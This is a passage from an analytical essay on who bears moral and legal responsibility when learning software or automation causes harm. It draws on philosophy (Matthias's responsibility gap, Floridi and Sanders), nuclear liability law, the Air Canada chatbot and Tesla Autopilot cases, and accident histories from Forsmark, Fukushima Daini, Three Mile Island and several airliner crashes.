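The philosopher Daniel Tigard rejects the need for suffering. *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) quotes his suggestion that artificial agents "can and should suffer the consequences of carrying out harmful behaviors", as a form of reinforcement learning. For example, a controller might close a valve in 30 per cent of cases of a certain kind, and one closure might injure somebody. Engineers could then give that action a low score and retrain the program until it closes the valve in only 1 per cent of such cases. The sanction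 would have worked in the sense that it changed the behaviour.

If ten plants run identical copies of a controller and only one copy has injured anybody, the engineers will retrain all ten. They would do the same if a simulation had exposed the fault before anyone was hurt. Retraining is much closer to recalling a faulty car than to punishing an offender, because it responds to what the program is likely to do rather than to what a particular copy did. The same problem arises for language-model agents, because many can run on one model at once, and it is unclear whether the wrongdoer would be the model or the copy running at the time.

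Punishment may have purposes that do not depend on the offender's feelings. *Robot Criminals*, a law article, argues that convicting a robot could censure what it did and ease the emotional harm to its victims. Véliz calls the punishment of robots "mere staging". The two views are compatible, since a staged conviction can comfort victims without being a punishment. Experiments could test whether victims would find it comforting or insulting.

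Sparrow's argument is strong against a machine that has nothing to lose. It would be weaker against an agent with lasting goals of its own, because a court could prevent the agent from pursuing them. Philosophers would still disagree about whether frustrating a goal counts as punishment if nobody experiences the frustration.

### Floridi and Sanders on accountability

In a 2004 paper, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders tried to avoid these problems by separating accountability from responsibility. They counted a system as a moral agent if it can do good or harm and is interactive (it responds to its surroundings), autonomous (it can change its state without direct prompting) and adaptive (it can change the rules by which it operates). They compared such systems to dogs. A search-and-rescue dog can save a life and a badly trained one can damage property, and we correct dogs without holding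 them morally responsible.

The trip circuit is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptive. A trained controller might qualify if it keeps learning in service, as in the Chinese plan for ADANES, but it probably would not if its engineers fix its settings before installing it. A language-model agent that plans its own work and remembers past results probably meets all three conditions.

Floridi and Sanders use "accountable" in a weak sense. An agent is accountable for a good or bad result if it was the source, and others can then modify, disconnect or delete it. Even a dog can be accountable in this sense, although accountability normally includes a duty to explain, which dogs don't have. Véliz objects that identifying something as a moral agent already involves judging it responsible. Johnson's more practical objection is that calling the machine an agent draws attention away from the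 people who built and deployed it.

Those who would treat machines as moral agents are right that investigators should be able to correct a dangerous machine without first working out which person was at fault. But aviation authorities already ground aircraft while the causes of a crash are unknown, and they don't need to call the aircraft a moral agent to do so.

In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin challenges the usual reading of Strawson by looking at how people use praise and blame in practice. Gogoshin argues that much of this praise and blame regulates behaviour. If that is all membership of a moral community requires, robots that reliably follow moral rules could belong. Strawson would probably have objected that this ignores the difference between resenting people and training them.

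### The comparison with companies

People hold companies responsible even though companies feel no pain or guilt. Courts fine them and the public blames them. Christian List argued in 2021 that companies and autonomous AI systems are importantly alike. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List's paper, explains that both have something like beliefs and goals and can act on them, and that their actions don't always reduce to the decisions of particular people. List concluded that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if engineers can make it function as a moral agent, or if somebody has agreed in advance to accept liability for it. To function as a moral agent, it would need to make moral judgements, have the relevant information and control its actions.

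Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject the comparison between corporate and AI responsibility because companies consist of people and act through people, and AI systems do neither. One argument for holding a company responsible is that its shareholders will then put checks on its managers. An AI system contains no shareholders or managers who could respond this way. Bhargava and Velasquez also doubt that companies are morally responsible at all. They argue that if members of the company are to blame for an act, the company has an excuse, and that if no member is to blame, it does not follow that the company is.

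When the NRC cited Purdue University over its faulty power readings, the university's staff could read the notice, explain the calibration error and correct it. A university has no feelings, but the people who answer for it may be embarrassed or worried about their jobs. Citing the instruments would have achieved nothing, because they cannot understand a notice or respond to it.

A language-model agent could at least read the notice and draft a reply. List's supporters could add that companies often improve after a fine because they want to keep their money, whether or not anybody feels guilty. If so, an agent that cared about its budget in the same practical sense might improve too. But *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* points out that the developer would most likely hold any money set aside for the AI's victims, so this would amount to ordinary company responsibility.

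The comparison with companies is therefore a fair reply to Sparrow, since it shows that we can sanction something that does not itself suffer. It is a weaker reply to Véliz because a company's members have feelings and moral understanding, and the comparison cannot show that responsibility is possible where nobody involved has either.

### Whether it would be bad policy

Véliz's second argument matters even if Semler is right. She writes that if people blame algorithms, those who designed, commissioned and checked them will escape blame, and others will have less reason to be careful. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 critique of List, also warns of companies using algorithms to evade responsibility.

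*Robot Criminals* replies that convicting a robot would not excuse its manufacturer, trainer or owner, and might even help to identify the people at fault. That is true under the law the article imagines, but juries and newspapers may still excuse those parties. The driving experiments by Awad and colleagues suggest that blaming one party can reduce the blame given to another, but none tested whether blaming a machine protects its manufacturer.

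Bhargava and Velasquez argue that people who set up a company to escape blame are to blame for doing so. The same should apply to anyone who installs a program for that purpose. That intent would be hard to prove, though, because most companies could truthfully say that they installed the program to save money or improve safety.

Joanna Bryson accepts that engineers may one day be able to build machines with every ability that moral agency requires, but she sees no good reason to build them, since people decide both what machines are like and what place they have in society. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke argue that nobody should be free to act in society unless they can respect other people's rights and take the blame for violating them. They would let a machine that cannot do this act only on behalf of a user who can.

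For a nuclear plant, the policy question is easier than the philosophical ones. Suppose the NRC licensed a program as an operator and suspended its licence after an accident. The owner could install another version the next day, and people living nearby would still want to know why the company had trusted the first one. Even if the program deserved blame for its own decision, it could not answer for the company's decision to trust it.

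## Who answers when no person made the decision

If a program cannot deserve blame, the obvious people to blame for what it does are those who built it, bought it or switched it on. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when the machine learns, it may be unfair to blame any of them.

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
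2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets that condition. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who uses it as described takes over control, and with it responsibility. If the machine does something else, responsibility goes back to the manufacturer.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules. No manual can describe what it will do next, and neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict it.
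4. Neither of them therefore has enough control over what the machine does in a particular case.
5. So when it causes harm, there may be nobody whom we can fairly blame.

Matthias uses a candle to illustrate the ordinary case of responsibility. If it burns a house down, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. His example of a learning machine is a set of lifts in an office tower that keeps adjusting to the traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lifts are not defective, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Its makers had to allow for mistakes without knowing which ones it would make.

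Matthias also mentions the controlling computer of a nuclear power plant, which works too fast and handles too many variables for a person to supervise in real time. But engineers can answer for an automatic reactor trip, so speed alone does not create a responsibility gap. The argument fits a controller that keeps learning in service, as the ADANES researchers plan. It fits less well if engineers freeze the controller's settings before installing it, because they can then at least test the version that will run.

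### The disputed step

The argument assumes that people who can't predict a particular action have too little control over it to deserve blame. Suppose a learning controller wrongly closes a cooling valve once in every 10,000 demands. If fifty plants each make 200 demands a year, they should expect a total of one wrong closure a year. Nobody can predict the plant or the day, but the supplier could know before the first sale that a wrong closure would happen somewhere.

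Matthias addressed this difficulty in footnotes. In one, he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point". In another, he says that even if 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly, errors are still possible, so the figure does not help to decide who is responsible. Yet people often deserve blame for harm that they could foresee only as a probability. A drunk driver may have no control over the car when it hits someone, and could not have predicted whom it would hit, but we blame the driver for the earlier decision to drive. Similarly, when a controller closes a valve, we can look to the earlier decision to install the controller.

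Matthias thinks society has little choice about using learning machines, because simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control or medical diagnosis. Accepting the risk may be reasonable if nothing safer would do the job. This defence does not apply to reactor control, because large plants have run for decades on fixed logic. A licensee that installed a learning controller would be choosing it over something that already worked.

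### Four gaps

People look for more than blame when a machine has made a decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps, including the one Matthias described, which they call the culpability gap. Suppose a software firm trains a controller on records from six plants and a seventh plant installs it. An instrument supplier later changes how a sensor filters its signal, and the regulator approves every step. The controller then misreads a combination of signals that nobody has seen before and shuts a valve. Everyone involved did competent work and so has a good excuse. Large organisations produced such cases long before AI, and philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Learning software makes it worse because part of the chain is now a program that even its developers may not be able to explain.

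A moral accountability gap opens when people become less able to explain their own conduct to each other. The paper's example is a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a program's diagnosis. In a control room, a supervisor might lower the reactor to 80 per cent power because forecasting software recommended it. When the next shift asks why, she can give no other reason. The crew then understands its plant a little less well than it did, even though nothing has gone wrong and nobody is accusing her.

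A public accountability gap occurs when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how automation moves discretion from the officials who handle cases to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors. For example, a nuclear regulator might use a contractor's program to decide which plants to inspect first. If people living near one plant ask why it has waited two years for an inspection, the agency may be unable to tell them because the contractor treats the ranking method as a trade secret.

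The active responsibility gap exists before anything goes wrong. People may not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or they may lack the skill or motivation to do it. An engineer training a reactor controller may believe that her task is to reduce its average error and that another department is responsible for safety. An operator may know that he should question the controller, but lack the training to do so and have a manager who dislikes delays.

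A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. A compensation fund would not help the crew that cannot explain why it reduced power. Software that accurately explained its reasoning would help that crew but would not make the engineer think about safety. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "solutionism" to criticise the idea that a new technical tool or law will be enough by itself.

### Whether the gap exists, and what harm it does

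The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that machines may create gaps in blame but asks why anyone should worry about them. The usual answer is that people who cannot be blamed will stop being careful. Königs replies that a manufacturer, programmer or operator who was negligent, reckless or malicious is still to blame, however autonomous the machine. On this view, a gap opens only when everyone has been careful, so the gap gives no one a reason to be careless.

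One of Champagne's two objections in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025) is that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is, because being able to assign responsibility is good and being unable to do so is therefore bad. But sometimes the correct finding is that nobody is to blame, as when a sensor fails in a way that no test could have caught.

The other objection is that Königs asks for the impossible when he wants engineers to foresee and limit what an autonomous machine does. Champagne writes that even "a company run by saints" would have no say in the machine's behaviour after release. That may be true of an imaginary machine with something like free will, but a real controller's behaviour depends heavily on its training data, its built-in limits and the equipment it can reach. The Purdue experimenters chose to connect their software to a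 weak auxiliary rod, even though they did not choose each movement the software made.

Champagne compares autonomous machines to a revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose cartoon bullets can decide where to go, and asks whether we would give such guns to the police. Presumably we would not, but if a police chief did hand them out and a bullet killed a bystander, most people would readily blame the chief. Champagne comes close to accepting this, since he wants the people who release autonomous machines to publicly take on the consequences beforehand.

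Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) goes further than Königs and denies that technology creates a responsibility gap at all. He argues that holding others responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. After an accident, people ask for explanations, apologies and changes as well as somebody to blame, and at a nuclear plant they can nearly always ask the licensee. This is a good reply to worries about accountability but is less convincing about blame, because the same flexibility lets people blame the wrong person, as the history of moral crumple zones suggests they sometimes do.

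A more surprising reply is that some responsibility gaps are welcome. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that people often face decisions in which every option does some wrong, and that handing these to a machine can spare them the burden. A plant manager might have to choose between venting radioactive gas towards a town and risking a much larger release. Whatever she does, she may feel guilty for the rest of her life. But people in the town would probably want to know that somebody had weighed their interests, and they would lose that assurance if a machine made the decision.

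### Whether it is wrong to install an unpredictable system

If the important decision is the one to install the machine, we need to know when that decision deserves blame. In the doctoral thesis *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) divides this problem in two. Porter first asks whose conduct to judge, and answers that we should judge the people who delegated the task, including those who designed, constrained and approved the system and those who put it to work on the day. Porter argues that it does not matter that they later lacked knowledge and control, because they agreed to give these up.

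Porter then asks whether those people deserve blame, and sets a deliberately strict standard. They deserve blame if they were negligent, if they weighed only the size and likelihood of the risk and left out moral values, or if their purpose did not justify exposing others to the risk.

One of Porter's examples is a care home that uses robots to help residents stand. The developers worked with physical therapists, and the robots adapt to each person. One day a resident phrases his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders. The injury traces back to the developers and to the people at the home who deployed the robot. Whether they deserve blame depends on whether helping residents stand and sparing staff the heavy lifting justified exposing him to that risk.

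A shift supervisor who switches on an automated controller because her employer requires it has not really chosen to delegate decisions to it. It is fair to hold her accountable for any resulting harm only if she could have refused to use the controller, or could at least have reported her doubts to someone with the power to act on them.

Installing an unpredictable system is not wrong in itself. Managers cannot predict exactly what a newly qualified operator will do in an emergency either. Suppose the fifty plants, each with 200 demands a year, had used a fixed-logic controller that wrongly closed the valve once in 2,000 demands. They would have had five wrong closures a year, and the learning controller would reduce this to one. If that one did no more damage than any of the five, it is hard to see what the companies did wrong by switching, even though they knew that an accident might follow.

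The case is different if nobody can say how bad the worst error might be, if a safer option exists, or if the company gets the benefit while its neighbours bear the risk. A licensee that let learning software move the main control rods to save on staff, with no independent system to trip the reactor, would deserve blame for an accident. It could not excuse itself by saying nobody could have predicted the software's action, because it knew the software was unpredictable when it decided to use it.

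Between these extremes, people need a standard of care. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare autonomous machines to bridges, which occasionally collapse without anyone being at fault. They think we can accept such failures if engineers have made them as rare as technically feasible and kept the risk to each person low. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers already know what careful bridge-building involves, while lawyers are still arguing over what care would mean for AI. Without an agreed standard, a licensee that installed learning software would find it hard to prove it had been careful enough.

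Matthias's gap therefore shrinks but does not disappear. Sometimes people will decide carefully and for good reasons, and the machine will still hurt somebody. Nobody deserves blame then, but the injured person still needs compensation and an explanation.

### How nuclear law avoids the question of fault

Nuclear law largely settles, before any accident happens, who must explain it and who must pay. Principle 1 of the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) places the prime responsibility for safety on the person or organisation responsible for the facility. The licensee keeps that responsibility for the life of the plant, and it "cannot be delegated". Designers, manufacturers and contractors also have duties, but the licensee must still verify the design and the quality of the equipment. A licensee that bought a faulty controller could not satisfy an inspector by referring her to the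 supplier. The principles bind the IAEA in its own work, and governments can choose to adopt them.

International treaties set who is liable for compensating victims of nuclear damage. Early in the development of nuclear power, governments wanted a way to compensate possible victims, according to the *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026) from WNTI, an industry body for nuclear transport. The Paris Convention followed in 1960. The second main treaty was adopted on 21 May 1963, according to the IAEA's reprint, *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1996), and came into force in 1977. Both treaties make the "operator" liable, meaning the company that runs the plant and not a person in the control room.

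To hold a nuclear operator liable under Article II of the *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, a victim has to prove only that a nuclear incident at the operator's installation, or involving its material, caused the damage. An archived government note, *Vienna, Paris and Brussels Conventions*, describes this liability as absolute, with no need to prove negligence. The main exceptions are acts of war and, in some circumstances, grave natural disasters. The treaties also make the operator the only party that victims can normally sue.

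If a learning controller caused a release, a farmer with contaminated land would not have to find out who trained the controller or whether anyone could have predicted its action. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and liability together and thinks the gap threatens both. The nuclear treaties show that someone can still be liable even if he is right about blame. One drawback of the treaties is that a software supplier that will not have to pay victims has less reason to be careful, unless the licensee insists on testing or writes a right to recover its costs into the contract.

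### The American arrangement

The United States has had its own nuclear liability system since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to the end of 2065. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the limits as of July 2025. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeds that, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. This second layer applies to reactors of 100 megawatts and above, and owners pay the same amount for each reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

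An accident that caused $2 billion of damage would use up the site's insurance and leave $1.5 billion for the reactor owners to share. They would pay about $15.8 million for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme. At the maximum charge, this second layer would provide about $15 billion. The owners may have to pay a further 5 per cent, which would bring the total for both layers to a little over $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more.

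American law removes the question of fault less completely than the treaties do. Victims sue under state law, and companies can argue that they were not at fault unless the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The NRC decided that Three Mile Island was not one. The insurance covers whoever turns out to be liable, including suppliers.

Small reactors have different liability limits. According to an older NRC document, written when the maximum charge was about $121 million per reactor, total liability for reactors below 100 megawatts was limited to $560 million per accident, and the government would cover up to $500 million of that. If that arrangement still applies, taxpayers would pay most of the cost of a serious accident at a microreactor with nobody on site.

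### Whether payment settles moral accountability

Under Price-Anderson, the owner of a reactor in Arizona could have to pay for an accident in Pennsylvania without having done anything it needed to explain. The company whose reactor failed would pay the same second-layer charge per reactor as every other owner. This is a sensible way to raise $15 billion, but the amount a company pays is almost unrelated to what it did.

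After the Three Mile Island accident, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs, according to the NRC, and the last litigation ended in 2003. Residents learned the cause of the accident from public inquiries, not from these payments.

Liability without fault can even remove one opportunity to get an explanation. Victims who have to prove negligence will demand the company's records and question its managers in court, while those who only have to prove damage can be paid sooner but have less reason to investigate. That is probably a good exchange for people who have lost their homes, provided that a regulator or a public inquiry then obtains the explanation. Payment meets the legal duty to compensate, but moral accountability also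 requires the people who chose the system to give their reasons and face consequences that insurance cannot cover.

### A chatbot, a Tesla and a British law

In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a dispute over whether Air Canada was liable for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket, contrary to the airline's policy. Air Canada denied liability. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission".

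The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. It did not ask whether anyone at the airline could have predicted the chatbot's answer. Because the chatbot was part of the website, the airline had to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and it had not shown that it did. The sum was small and the ruling does not bind other courts, but the tribunal traced the harm to the organisation that installed the system.

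A much larger American case also involved a person at the controls. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while reaching for a dropped phone (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported that the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible.

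Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla says a pretrial agreement would limit the total to $172 million even if it loses its appeal, but the plaintiffs dispute this (Michigan Public, 2025).

The plaintiffs said the car should have had three more features: software to block Autopilot on roads like that one, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The first two would have controlled how the driver and Autopilot worked together. One of Florida's tests for a defective product is whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. A jury using that test does not need to find that anyone foresaw this particular crash.

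The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It points out that McGee was overriding the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and warns that such verdicts will discourage companies from adding safety technology at all. This is a serious argument about the design standard, but it is less persuasive as a reason to hold the driver solely responsible, since a company that sells a system requiring constant attention can expect some drivers not to give it.

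The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. In September, the plaintiffs told the appeals court that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). If the verdict stands, it will count against the idea that the nearest person always takes the blame, although the jury put two-thirds of the blame on McGee.

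Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle who is responsible in advance, much as nuclear licensing does. Before the government authorises a car to drive itself, an organisation, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must accept responsibility for how it drives. The car must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is driving itself. The organisation can be fined or lose its authorisation, and its managers can be prosecuted if it hides safety information.

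A 2018 law makes the insurer pay victims first and later recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 Act also provides for inspectors who investigate crashes without deciding who was to blame. Because different bodies handle payment, punishment and investigation, a victim can be paid before the inspectors finish.

The government aimed to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027, so courts have had little chance to test it. The hardest cases will probably involve handovers. When a car asks the person inside to take over, that person's immunity from prosecution ends after a set period. In another of Porter's examples, a self-driving car gives its occupant too few seconds to take control, and it hits a child. If regulators allow periods that are too short, the Act could put the blame back on a person who had no real chance to prevent the crash.

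## How people and machines have coped with failures nobody planned for

The case for a human decision-maker depends partly on the prediction that a qualified person will handle events the designers missed better than the equipment would. Investigators have described several such emergencies almost minute by minute. At two nuclear plants and on an Australian airliner, people made up for gaps in the design. At Three Mile Island, operators cut back equipment that was working correctly. In three airliner crashes, the crews had to take over from the automation or counteract it, and failed.

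### Forsmark 1, 2006

On 25 July 2006, a switching mistake in the high-voltage yard outside Sweden's Forsmark plant caused a short circuit that sent a voltage surge through Unit 1. The reactor had four parallel emergency power systems, each with a diesel generator and a battery-backed supply for instruments and controls. The surge knocked out the battery-backed supply in two of them. All four diesels started, but two could not connect to the plant because connecting them required power from the failed supplies. Nobody had foreseen such an event, so the plant's safety analysis did not cover it, according to the Swedish regulators SKI and SSI in *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007).

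The reactor tripped automatically about half a minute after the short circuit, and pumps on the two systems that still had power kept water flowing into it. Screens in the control room went dark, and the operators had no indication that half the control rods had gone in, so they checked the neutron detectors, which showed that the reaction had stopped. After 22 minutes they restored power to the other two systems by hand, and after 45 minutes they recorded the reactor as stable. The regulators write that the crew reconnected power from the outside grid, while KSU (2007), the Swedish industry's training company, writes in one passage that they connected the two idle diesels.

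The core at Forsmark was not close to damage. Swedish plants are designed to need no help from operators in the first half-hour. Two of the four power systems were enough to cool the reactor, and the water never fell lower than 1.9 metres above the core. The surviving half of the automatic equipment kept the core safe from a fault that its designers had not considered, and the operators shortened a period of reduced protection. According to KSU, the company and the regulator thought the core would very probably have melted if all four systems had failed and nobody had started to correct the fault for eight hours. They thought that if no diesel had connected and the backup grid line had also been dead, the crew would have had 40 to 60 minutes to find another source of power.

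Although the cause was new to the crew, most of their response was familiar. They followed emergency procedures they had practised on a simulator, checking the reaction, the water level and the cooling. Such procedures slightly weaken the argument from unforeseen failures, because designers who cannot list every cause of trouble may still be able to list the few things a reactor always needs.

People had also helped cause the problem. In 2005 the plant had fitted new protective devices that worked only if the three phases of the electricity supply came in the right order. Nobody realised this, so the tests after installation missed a wrong connection. If the devices had worked, the dead systems would have regained power automatically. The regulator put the whole company under special supervision. In January 2007 it also asked prosecutors to consider whether the managers had broken the law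 by keeping the reactor hot for about a day after the incident, when the rules required them to start cooling it down at once.

### Fukushima Daini, 2011

Fukushima Daini stands about 10 kilometres from Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down after the earthquake of 11 March 2011. All four reactors at Daini shut down automatically from full power. The tsunami then reached about 7 metres on the seaward side, although the plant was designed for no more than 5.2 metres, according to *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi* (2012), a review by INPO, the American nuclear industry's safety body. The water flooded the buildings that housed the pumps that carried reactor heat to the sea. Unit 3 kept one working set of these pumps, but Units 1, 2 and 4 lost all of theirs.

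One power line from the grid survived, so operators could keep water over the fuel, first with a pump driven by the reactor's steam and then with pumps meant for topping up the water supply. But they had no way to remove the heat, and by the early morning of 12 March, the pools that absorb steam inside the containment had passed 100°C at all three units.

The site superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, sent people out around midnight to inspect the damage while tsunami warnings were still in force. A military cargo plane and a convoy of trucks brought replacement motors. Masuda (2014), in *East Japan Earthquake on March 11, 2011 and Emergency Response*, recalls that about 200 people then laid 9 kilometres of temporary cable within a day, a job that would usually take 20 people more than a month. *The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini* puts the time at 30 hours and the weight of the cable at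 about 5 kilograms a metre, or some 45 tonnes in total. It also describes Masuda refusing a quicker plan because it might have overloaded the equipment at Unit 3, the only reactor that still had cooling.

TEPCO's *Chronology of Main Events at Fukushima Daini Nuclear Power Station* records that the company declared the loss of heat removal at 18:33 on 11 March. Workers restored heat removal at Unit 1 about 55 hours later, at Unit 2 after 61 hours and at Unit 4 after 69. The last reactor reached cold shutdown at 07:15 on 15 March.

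This is the best case here for keeping people at a plant, since no automatic system could have replaced the motors or carried the cable. But it is weaker evidence about who should make decisions. Software might have worked out which motors to replace and where to run the cable, and the same 200 people could have carried out its plan. Masuda used judgement when he refused to risk Unit 3, though a program with accurate information about the damage might have reached the same conclusion.

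The same company's staff did worse at Daiichi. At Unit 3, operators shut down a working injection pump before they had another source of water ready, and the reactor received no water for more than six hours. The crews at Daini generally made sure that the next source worked before they switched to it. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012), from the Japanese government's inquiry, makes this comparison and calls the response at Daiichi inappropriate, even though it accepts that Daini's staff had outside power and better working conditions. INPO warns against concluding from hindsight that different actions would have completely prevented the accident. Daiichi had lost every outside power line and, at Units 1, 2 and 4, its batteries too. Both plants had trained people with the authority to act, so the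 surviving equipment probably explains more of the difference than the people.

### Qantas Flight 72, 2008

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began sending false readings. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain took manual control. Two minutes later the flight-control computers pushed the nose down so hard that almost everyone who was not strapped in was thrown against the ceiling.

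The designers had expected a unit to fail. The computers compared three measurements of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and normally used two of them. If one of those two differed sharply from the others, the computers ignored it and relied on a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well unless the false readings came in spikes 1.2 seconds apart. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's accident investigators, explains that peer reviews, a formal safety assessment and simulations had all missed the flaw.

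The captain pulled back on his control stick, which at first seemed to have no effect, and the aircraft lost 650 feet before it responded. The crew started working through the fault messages, one of which required them to switch a flight-control computer off and on again. Soon after they did, the nose dropped a second time, according to the ATSB's preliminary report, *In-flight upset* (2008). The timing gave the pilots good reason to stop trusting the system, though it does not prove that the reset caused the second dive. The captain's speed and altitude readings kept jumping, so he turned to the standby instruments and the other pilot's display. The crew landed at the nearest suitable airport about 50 minutes after the first dive. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, and nobody died.

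The ATSB judged the crew's response timely and appropriate, but it also thought the flaw was very unlikely to have led to anything worse. The pilots probably helped most by working out which instruments were reliable and getting the injured to a hospital, rather than by pulling out of a fatal dive.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island Unit 2 stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened to let out excess pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped from the reactor. The valve's light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. When the signal stopped, the light went out and the operators believed the valve had closed.

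About two minutes after the start, emergency pumps began forcing roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. Within a few minutes the operators had stopped one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than a tenth of that. They did so because the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor that holds a cushion of steam to control the pressure, and their training had taught them never to let the tank fill completely. The level was rising because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank.

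Unlike the pilots in the crashes described below, this crew had time. The fuel stayed covered with water for more than an hour and a half, and turning the pumps back up during that time would probably have saved it. About two hours and twenty minutes into the accident, a supervisor from the next shift looked at the readings afresh and had a backup valve closed, which stopped the leak. By then much of the core had overheated, and about half of it eventually melted.

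A lock that stopped anyone from turning down the pumps would have saved the reactor, but a similar lock on the accumulator valves would have made matters worse later in the same accident. The NRC changed the instructions for the pumps, telling plants to leave them running until the water in the reactor was well below its boiling point. Operators still made the decision, but they had to base it on a measurement that would have revealed the mistake made during the accident.

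### When the crew and the automation worked against each other

In the crash of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009, the automation did roughly what its designers intended. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall, because it depends on reliable speed readings. The pilots had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet, at night. The false readings lasted about a minute at most. But the pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, stalled, and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

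The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The designers had programmed it to switch off when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because they assumed such a reading must be false. In this deep stall the measured speed really did fall that low, so the warning later stopped while the pilot held the nose up and started again when he lowered it, even though lowering it was correct.

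The two pilots had also not settled who was in charge. The captain had gone to rest ten minutes earlier. AeroSafety World (2012), summarising the French investigators' report, writes that he did not clearly name his replacement but implied it was the pilot at the controls, although the other copilot was much more experienced. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, too late to make sense of what he saw.

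On the Boeing 737 MAX, the crews had to counteract software that was acting on false data. Boeing had added the software, called MCAS, to push the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, and the pilots' manual did not describe MCAS.

On 29 October 2018, a badly calibrated sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of Lion Air Flight 610 soon after take-off from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than twenty times, then handed the controls to the first officer, who did not counter it strongly enough. The aircraft crashed about twelve minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 switched off the motor that MCAS was using, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. They were flying too fast to turn the backup wheel by hand, so they switched the motor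 back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds. A congressional inquiry later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. The NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the nose-down push without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. A reactor analyst would call the pilots' expected response a credited human action, and Swedish reactor designers allow operators 30 minutes for such an action.

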